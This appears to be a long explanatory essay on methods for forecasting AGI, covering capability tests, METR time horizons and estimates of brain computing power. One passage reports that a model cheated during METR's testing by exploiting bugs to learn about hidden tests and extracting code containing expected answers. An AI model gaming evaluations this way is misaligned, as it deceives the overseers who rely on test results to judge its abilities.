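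Some forecasters have turned the paradox into a rule that whatever is hard for people will be easy for AI, and vice versa. Narayanan argues that nobody has tested this rule and that it comes from the choice of examples. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers rarely discuss these tasks. The ones they do discuss are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox seems to hold everywhere.

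Narayanan thinks the rule has made people too confident that AI will soon be superhuman at scientific research or running a company, since these tasks involve reasoning. He also thinks it has made them too relaxed about robots, which could improve as suddenly as computer vision did. In his view, reasoning is easy for AI only where the rules are fixed and feedback is quick. Mathematics fits that description fairly well, since computers can check proofs.

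The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, warned against inferring a machine's wider abilities from its performance on one task. Brooks (2017) listed this among seven common mistakes in predicting the future of AI. When a person does a task well, we can usually guess what else that person can do, because certain abilities tend to go together in people, but they don't go together in the same way in machines. Newman gives the example of GPT-5, which could solve PhD-level problems in mathematics and science but often misjudged which questions it needed to think about before answering.

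A single failure can be just as misleading. Brooks wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, and that AI was therefore a long way from writing better AI than people could. By June 2025, Patel could give Anthropic's Claude Code a vague description and have a working application ten minutes later. Whether coding is about to disappear as a job is a separate question. Brooks has denied that it is (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and in June 2026 Patel was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028.

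When a machine does something new, people often call it a first step towards general intelligence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell gives the examples of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he borrowed from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon. The mistake is to assume that all AI research lies on one continuous path to AGI, so that any improvement brings AGI closer.

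Watson fits the comparison well because, as Narayanan notes, it excelled in demonstrations and then failed in practical use. GPT-3 fits much less well. OpenAI kept building on the same approach, and six years later its models were solving open problems in mathematics. Anyone who dismissed GPT-3 as a monkey in a tree would have badly underestimated what came next, though nobody knows yet whether this approach leads to AGI.

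Critics often accuse skeptics of redefining intelligence whenever a machine passes the latest test. Patel defends some of this redefining in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It couldn't, even though AI had overcome what he had considered the main obstacles: general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning. He concluded that his earlier idea of AGI had been too narrow.

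Changing the list of abilities that AGI requires seems reasonable as long as the forecaster keeps the goal fixed, for example at automating 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. A forecaster who keeps making the goal harder will always find AGI equally far away. Relying on an old test after machines have passed it, when they still can't do the work, leads to announcing AGI too early.

Comparing AI with the average person can lead forecasters to overestimate how useful it is now and underestimate its later effect. Patel argues, in a passage reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Grilo, 2026), that the most capable people contribute a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work. A model that matches the median worker will therefore be less useful than it seems, but once models match the best workers, their effect could be much larger than people expect.

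### When a missing ability is a real obstacle

Gaps in what AI can do can still matter despite these errors. Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast, with tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten, and wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast blog in June 2025 that their main problem was that they never got better. A human editor learns from mistakes and gradually picks up what the audience likes, but a model starts each session without that experience, so the user can only write longer instructions. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on the mistake.

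Most tests would miss this problem, because they score separate attempts at well-defined tasks and don't measure whether a system would do better after six months in the job. Someone who has tried to delegate real work to AI may therefore know something that no test score shows.

People who know a job well can also notice obstacles that AI researchers overlook. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said AI would struggle with her work, which had recently involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that they could easily train a model to do that. Both may have been right, because training a model for that one task would be easy, but the biologist's job includes many small tasks that differ between laboratories and from day to day, and training a model for each would cost more than it was worth.

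Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role. One *AI 2027* writer replied that he agreed with Patel about most other things, including roughly when AI would be able to do a small business's taxes, but expected AI to overcome this obstacle by the end of 2028. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the gap was a matter of degree. Models, like people, can notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, but they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example.

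That second weakness is large. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Companies train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens uses 50,000 times as many as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion uses a million times as many.

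Patel concludes that people must learn most of what they know during their lives rather than inherit it through evolution, because the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes.

Larger models learn more from the same amount of data. Patel used the Chinchilla law, a formula from research on scaling, to work out how much this could help close the gap. In this formula, one part of a model's prediction error shrinks as the model gets more parameters, and another shrinks as it gets more data. An infinitely large model would eliminate the first part. The second could then almost double without making the model worse overall, which would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about ten. That is far too little to close the gap, so people probably have a more efficient way of learning, not just bigger networks.

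However, AI may not need to learn as efficiently as people to do most of the work people do, because a company can train a model once and spread the cost over billions of uses. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people do.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a similar argument about speed. Suppose that, as AI takes over more research, three successive advances would take 12, 6 and 3 months. If inefficient learning makes each one take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Progress still accelerates, though the three advances take 31.5 months in total instead of 21.

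### How Patel's forecast moved to 2030

Patel gave a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040 in a 2025 interview with the Limitless Podcast. That December, he expected it within "the next decade or two". Some people had told him that AI companies only needed to build an automated researcher, which would then work out how to make AI learn like a person. He found this very implausible because the researcher itself would lack a child's basic learning abilities.

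By November 13, 2026, he had changed his mind and thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The gap that had worried him was still there. Eleven days later he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. But he no longer believed that AI had to close this gap before it could automate AI research.

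Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why language models knew so much about many fields yet never connected ideas from them to make discoveries. By 2026 they were doing this in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also argued that these abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want to know which methods work and don't need a theory of why.

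His argument depends on whether success in mathematics is a good guide to success in AI research. If it isn't, he is making the mistake that Brooks described. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, argued that researchers first have to define a measure of progress that AI can't cheat on, and that this is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how accurately a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

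He also cited METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. This supports his view that AI is speeding up research. But he and his critics already agree that AI is strong at well-scoped tasks, and the finding provides little evidence about the rest of the job.

Several other forecasters moved their dates closer that month. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought many of them were making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported much of the same evidence. If so, a sudden change in someone's forecast may reflect how long they had relied on an outdated impression rather than how much AI has improved in the meantime.

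Erdil has also shortened his estimate, but he still expects a much longer wait than Patel. *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 podcast episode with him and Tamay Besiroglu, compared AI to the industrial revolution, which depended on changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as on more horsepower. By November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, AI would start improving itself fast enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months, without more computing power or outside data. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought this was more likely than not. He accepts that today's systems learn inefficiently, but expects that weakness to disappear soon after AI takes over AI research. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence yet to be confident of that.

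## Scoring AI systems against human abilities

Erdil and Kokotajlo both know today's AI systems well, but they disagree about how much the systems' weaknesses matter. A standard test gives forecasters a common starting number and lets them check later how much it has changed, though it can't settle this disagreement. Two well-known measures are the AGI score, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and METR's time horizon.

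### The AGI score

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed the AGI score in *A Definition of AGI*. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence and made each worth 10 percent of the total. Psychologists built the theory from a century of research on which mental abilities tend to go together in people.

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
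|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
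| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts quickly without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tests are easy for people. To test long-term storage, for example, an examiner might ask the system to summarize the end of a story it read the day before. But a score of 100 percent requires mastery of all ten areas, so many college graduates would probably fall short. The tests leave out physical skills and specialized job knowledge, and Hendrycks and his co-authors don't offer them as a direct predictor of automation.

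Some tests that compare AI systems with humans specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and people grade the answers. This makes it harder for a company to raise a model's score by training it on the test, but two graders may give the same system different totals.

### What 57 percent means

GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. If scores keep rising at that pace, the remaining 43 points will take another 42 months, and AGI will arrive in early 2029.

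The scores for each area make that date look doubtful. Ten of the 30 points gained came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it had neither sense. Developers can add those senses only once. Of the 43 points still missing, 23 are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4. Extending the trend in each area separately would therefore give no date for those three.

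Points can also take very different amounts of work to gain. Suppose ordinary engineering closed every gap except memory storage within two years of GPT-5, and memory storage took eight. The score would rise from 57 percent to 90 percent in 2027, then stay there for six years until AI reached AGI in 2033.

Karnofsky's doubts about scales of AI progress apply to test scores too. As Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, a higher score is some evidence that one system is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better.

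The total also depends on the weights. A forecaster who cares most about academic work might give 20 percent each to knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and divide the other 20 percent equally among the remaining six areas. GPT-4 then scores 39 percent and GPT-5 scores 79 percent, and a straight line through those scores reaches 100 percent in November 2026. A forecaster who thinks memory is the main obstacle might instead give 20 percent to each of the three memory areas and divide the other 40 percent equally among the remaining seven. GPT-4 then scores 24 percent and GPT-5 scores 44 percent, and the line reaches 100 percent in 2032.

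Requiring a system to pass every area changes the result even more. If the pass mark is 9 out of 10, GPT-4 passes in no areas and GPT-5 in three. If the lowest area score becomes the overall score, both systems get zero, which shows no progress between 2023 and 2025. Hendrycks and his co-authors have some sympathy for this view. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and note that a system could score 90 percent and still have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

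### From missing points to a date

Adam Khoja, one of the 33 co-authors, used the missing points to make a forecast. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), he and Hiscott sorted the gaps by the kind of advance each one needs: ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a change as large as the transformer. Like the earlier method, this one starts from a list of unsolved problems, but the list comes from a published test.

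They expected ordinary engineering to close every gap but one, mostly because scores on narrower tests were already rising. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent in August 2025, while people average 88.9 percent. At that rate, models would match people about ten months after GPT-5's score. The evidence was weaker for intuitive physics. The best models did only slightly better than chance when researchers asked them whether events in videos were physically possible.

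The exception was long-term memory storage, the weakness Patel noticed in his podcast work. Khoja and Hiscott thought that giving models long records to read couldn't replace weeks or months of experience, and that solving the problem would take a breakthrough like the one behind reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and 80 percent by the end of 2030. That threshold is a little lenient, because a model with full marks everywhere else could pass it with slightly more than half the points for memory storage.

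It is too early to say whether those dates are right, but some of the reasoning behind them seems to have held up. Khoja and Hiscott suspected that models did badly on visual puzzles because of poor perception rather than poor reasoning. A year later, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found that failures of visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers on a test of easy questions, and that extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. Engineers have not finished fixing the perception problem.

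Memory also still looks like an obstacle. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when software preserved its reasoning, so some of its apparent reasoning failures were memory failures. Such software may be enough for a puzzle, but apparently not for a job like editing Patel's videos.

### How METR measures time horizon

METR's time horizon puts every task on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete it, so no one has to decide how much weight to give mathematics compared with memory.

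Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest tasks, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a financial program run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

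METR timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience as they tried the tasks. It collected more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours and used the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) For tasks without usable times, it relied on estimates.

AI systems then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures:

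p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of success, and t is the time a person takes to do the task. METR estimates h and β for each system. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The number β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. If the ratio is five, a system with a 50 percent horizon of one hour has an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 minutes and a 20 percent chance of completing one that takes five hours. The same curve implies a 99 percent horizon of about 17 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

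A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its own horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

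### The results

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50 percent horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found faster growth in recent years. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

The first four rows of this table come from that update. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, those figures made her January forecast for the end of the year look far too low. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures for Claude Mythos Preview.

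| Model | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 (2025) | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

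The last two intervals overlap so much that the measurements can't show which of those models is better, because METR had too few long tasks. In November 2026 METR published new results with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

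### When AI could complete a month-long task

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If GPT-6 Astra had a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 4.2, or 2.1 doublings, to reach one month. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes a little over seven months, so the horizon would reach one month in April 2027.

A forecaster who wants 80 percent reliability has to start from a shorter horizon. With the ratio of five, Astra's 80 percent horizon would be eight hours, and reaching 167 hours would take 4.4 doublings. Its 99 percent horizon would be less than 12 minutes, and reaching 167 hours would take 9.8 doublings, though this estimate relies on a part of the curve that METR hasn't measured well.

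| Doubling time | 50 percent success | 80 percent success | 99 percent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (latest) | April 2027 | January 2028 | August 2029 |
| 4.3 months (since 2023, as of January 2026) | June 2027 | April 2028 | March 2030 |
| 7 months (original trend) | November 2027 | April 2029 | May 2032 |

The dates differ by five years, although every row uses the same model and task length. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach a 50 percent horizon of one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even the original, slower doubling time now gives a date before that range, because horizons have grown so quickly since then.

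"A month" here means a month for someone new to the project. When METR compared outside contractors with the people who maintained its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. AI performance matched predictions based on the contractors' times. If that ratio applied to longer work, a task that took a contractor a month (167 hours) would take an experienced insider 9 to 33 hours, or roughly one to four working days.

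### What the tests miss

Tests stop being informative when AI systems can solve nearly every problem on them. The website for SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, used to advertise that ordinary people beat every model, based on nine people who had averaged 83.7 percent and a top score of 81.9 percent from the best model, Claude Fable. The claim is now crossed out.

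METR also ran short of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to tasks of a day, a week, a month and a year, therefore leaves out models above that limit. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. With so few hard tasks, small decisions about the analysis began to affect the results. When METR (2026) corrected one statistical mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent, while older models' horizons changed less.

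Cheating made the numbers even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs to learn about hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. By September, METR (2026) was using only five tasks to test the capabilities of Claude Opus 5.5.

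Harder tasks would help with saturation, but they would not correct the bias in how researchers choose tasks. A computer could score the answers to all of METR's original tasks. Companies can use the same kind of automatic scoring to train models by trial and reward, so AI should improve fastest on these tasks. Toby Ord raised this concern in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

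METR's November tests included work that is harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a forecaster who expects AI to automate that research can't assume that a long time horizon on software tasks is enough.

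Horizons also look much shorter inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Even on easy tasks, an average score can hide how often a system fails. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that are simple for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They chose questions that it would be surprising for a leading model to fail, and grouped them into sets of four close variants. The best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

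Occasional slips could explain most of that drop, since four independent answers that are each 97 percent reliable will all be right only 89 percent of the time. Similarly, a system that gets each step right 97 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete a 23-step job only about half the time. People make mistakes too, but they often notice them, so a forecaster needs to know how well AI systems recover from errors as well as how often they make them.

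The date also depends on which time horizon a forecaster treats as AGI. Choosing a year of work (2,000 hours) instead of a month adds 3.6 doublings, which take 13 months at the latest rate and 25 months at the original one. Forecasting models that take time horizon as an input require the same choice. The AGI score has a fixed end point, but only because Hendrycks and his co-authors defined 100 percent as AGI.

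Equal increases on METR's scale may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes people. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

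### The case for extending the trend

Forecasters who rely on METR's trend accept many of these objections but think they affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If every measurement is ten times too high, the horizon must double another 3.3 times to reach any given length. That delays a forecast by a year at 3.6 months per doubling, or by almost two years at seven months. An error that large would invalidate a claim about what AI can do today but would affect a forecast for the 2030s much less.

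*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports the distinction. Plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. One untested source of bias is that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its fastest engineers. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown even faster than METR reports.

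The trend also appears outside METR's cleanest tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for "messiness", based on factors such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels. Ord was concerned about automatic scoring, but he thought the trend was so clear that METR was probably measuring something real.

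METR found that exponential growth fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. Growth has not slowed since then. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the forecasters behind *AI 2027* as calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

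Naam's comparison is harder to answer. If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's tests, they would lag by five doublings, or about 18 months at the latest rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. If growth stays that slow, the lag will keep getting longer, and forecasters can't correct for it by adding a fixed delay. Four months of data from one company are too little to tell whether the slower growth will continue.

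## Matching the computing power of the human brain

The oldest hardware method estimates when a computer as fast as the brain will be affordable, without scoring any AI system. The best-known version comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who revised his estimates several times from 1974 onwards.

### Moravec's calculation

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its function fairly well and robot vision programs already did something similar.

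1. The retina reports edges and movements at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. A million detections take 100 million instructions, and repeating them ten times a second takes a billion, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much computing for its size, the whole brain is worth 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

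Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He was estimating the computing power an efficient program would need to do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, without simulating each neuron.

The third step is the weakest. Moravec compared volumes, but he also gave the retina 100 million neurons, so by neuron count the brain is only 1,000 times as large and the estimate falls a hundredfold. He preferred volume because two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should favor the most computing per cubic centimeter. He admitted that the retina may do more computing for its volume than other tissue, because vision is so important, or less, because the retina has to stay thin and transparent.

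Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Since the two players were almost equally good, the estimate is consistent with the match if Kasparov's brain applied its computing power to chess with an efficiency of about 1/30.

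This is weak support, because the only reason to choose 1/30 is that it makes the numbers match. If the brain were a hundred times as powerful, an efficiency of 1/3,000 would sound just as plausible. The result also depends on how good the chess program is. A programmer named Hippke later slowed down Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, and estimated that it would play at Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer. Moravec estimated that the computers available to AI programs in 1994 ran at about 30 MIPS. With an efficiency of 1/30, that gives 900 MIPS for the whole brain, which is less than he thought the retina alone needed.

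Moravec turned his estimate into a date by assuming that human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. His essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* describes the personal computers of 1999 as a million times too weak, a gap of 20 doublings. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years until 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. At those rates, the gap would close in 2039, 2029 and 2019 respectively. In 1998, Moravec had forecast the 2020s.

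### What Moravec actually predicted

Critics and defenders disagree about whether these forecasts were about hardware or working AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec, speaking in 1988, predicts "strong AI" in about 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this was probably a misreading. He quoted a passage from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* that gives one date for when a "humanlike" computer would be available as a $10 million supercomputer and a later date for a $1,000 personal computer.

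Moravec's own account supports Christiano. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he describes how his estimate of the brain's computing speed rose from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second. The table combines that history with dates from his other writings and a 2009 forecast that Muehlhauser reports.

| Year of forecast | Brain's rate, operations per second | Hardware he expected | When |
|---|---|---|---|
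| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about 10 years, with an effort like the Apollo program |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Supercomputer costing tens of millions | Within a decade |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | In the 2020s |
| 2009 | Not stated | $1,000 computer | 2029 to 2039 |

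The 2010 date therefore refers to a supercomputer with enough power, and Moravec didn't expect anyone to use one for AI. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of people were available.

Moravec expected working AI to arrive after the necessary hardware became cheap. Daniel Kokotajlo found a prediction in *Mind Children* that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by about 2038. In 1998 Moravec thought it would take computers another half century to match people at their strongest skills, such as social interaction and hand-eye coordination. In his *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots*, he expected robots with computers running 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050, at least 20 years after he expected the hardware to become cheap.

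Moravec's 1988 forecast for supercomputers was right. In 2004, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and the cluster ran at more than 10 trillion operations per second. Yudkowsky, who is critical of the method and dates the milestone to 2008, says that Moravec "just about nailed this part".

### Other estimates of the brain's rate

In a comment on Moravec's 1998 essay, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg suggested a figure a hundred times higher. He divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into about 10⁸ columns of neurons with 10¹⁴ links between them. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction to handle, the total is 10¹⁶ instructions per second. Moravec objected that counting signals measures how busy the brain is, not how much useful computing it does.

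*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is the most thorough investigation. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy and compared four methods of estimating the answer.

The first method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. For example, if the brain has 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), each passes on one signal a second, and a computer needs ten operations to model each signal, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

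The second method, Moravec's, takes the computation needed for a part of the brain whose function computers can already approximate, in his case the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody is sure how much computation it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher estimates than Moravec's.

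The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, and if each FLOP erases at least one bit, that is also the limit in FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks the brain is unlikely to need more than the limit. The fourth method, which he discusses only briefly, uses the amount of information that parts of the brain send one another.

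Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance of needing more than 10²¹. He warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored lower numbers. Most later estimates from online discussions of his report fall between 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁵, but none is as detailed as his.

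These figures describe how much computing power would be enough, and a well-designed machine might need less. A neuron can rarely fire more than about 200 times a second, so the brain must perform an enormous number of operations in parallel. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* points out that a chip can carry out a billion steps in sequence each second, and that some problems take far fewer operations when each step can use the result of the last. Yudkowsky objects more broadly that nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs at any given level of knowledge about how to build it.

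A computer could also match the brain's FLOP/s but lack enough memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each synapse, or 100 terabytes, and expected computers to keep up because memory and speed had always grown together. On the chips that now run AI, speed has grown faster than memory. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. Memory size and the rate at which chips can read from memory took more than twice as long to double. At those rates, chips become about 130 times as fast over ten years but have only about eight times as much memory.

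### What the hardware costs now

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a measure that multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. Dividing by 16 gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ 16-bit operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, just short of Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴. At the current rate of improvement, the average would have passed it in 2026.

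Moravec's 1998 forecast for the price of hardware has nominally come true. The comparison slightly overstates his accuracy, because the $1,000 covers only a share of a much more expensive chip, without the rest of the computer, and the speed is a theoretical maximum. AI chips are also specialized for the arithmetic that neural networks use, whereas Moravec had general-purpose computers in mind. He thought a general-purpose machine might need ten or more times the resources of a specialized one to do the same task.

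Epoch AI finds that computing performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, the same performance becomes ten times cheaper in just under six years. Over a longer period and a wider range of graphics processors, Epoch AI found a tenfold improvement every 8.17 years. The table shows when $1,000 worth of chips would match different estimates of the brain's computing power if either trend continued from the end of 2025.

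| Brain's rate in FLOP/s | At the recent pace | At the longer-run pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Moravec 1988, Carlsmith's low end) | Already reached | Already reached |
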